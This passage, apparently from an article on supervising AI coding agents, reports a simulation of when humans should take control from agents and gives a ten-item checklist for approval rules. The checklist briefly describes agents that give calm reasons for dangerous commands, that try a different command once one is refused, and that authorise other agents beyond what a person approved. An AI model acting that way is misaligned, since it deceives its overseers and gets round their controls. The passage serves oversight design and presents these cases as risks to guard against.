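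In a simulation, Yan and colleagues had software learn by trial and error when to switch modes. The simulation penalized factors including human time, checking, handovers and unstable results. The software learned to take over more urgently after a cluster of mistakes, then to check less and hand control back as the effect of those mistakes faded. A project may therefore still need checking for a while after its quality recovers.

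When the project started in autonomous mode, the share of time under human control depended heavily on the assumptions:

- It was 0.9% when mistakes had half their normal tendency to cause others, 46.4% at the normal level and 73.6% at one and a half times that level.
- It fell from 76.0% to 13.7% when the fixed cost of human time rose from 25% below normal to 25% above.

The software was more likely to stay in whichever mode it started in when the penalty for handovers was higher. Someone directing four agents has to neglect three of them to take over the fourth, which raises the penalty for using human time. Under the model, that person would then take over less often, unless the mistakes are serious.

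Yan and colleagues also found that past mistakes helped to predict new ones in both sets of real agent runs they examined, although one set had only 52 mistakes in the sessions set aside for testing. The benefits of switching were shown only in the simulation. It assumes that checking works and that the supervisor sees mistakes promptly, but a supervisor with several agents often doesn't. The model also treats switching as gradual, so a dangerous action still needs an immediate stop.

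Auto mode's limit of three blocks in a row is a cruder version of the same idea, but it is much easier to explain to a new supervisor.

### A checklist for approval rules

1. Can someone undo every action that goes ahead without approval? Test this by actually undoing a few.
2. How many requests will one person get in a day with all the agents running? In simulations of approval fatigue, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that fewer requests help only if the remaining ones are those that matter.
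3. Does a request explain what the action will do? An agent can give a calm reason for a dangerous command, so *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends showing the system's own warning before the agent's description. Dangerous requests should also look different from routine ones.
4. What happens if nobody answers? A request should never approve itself, and stopping the agent should cancel any that are still open.
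5. Can the person reject a whole approach as well as a single action? Otherwise, an agent that may not delete a file with one command might try another.
6. How long does permission last? Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a lasting preference. Permission for one task should not automatically carry over to the next.
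7. Can one agent authorise another to do something the person never approved?
8. Which pattern of mistakes makes the agent stop completely, and who takes over?
9. Do people catch dangerous requests? Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, caution that an operator's presence does not guarantee oversight. Plant a few harmless fakes early and late in a shift, and count how many people refuse them.
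10. Do supervisors still see enough of the work to understand it? Have them read an agent's first few runs in full, and later compare an occasional summary with the complete record.
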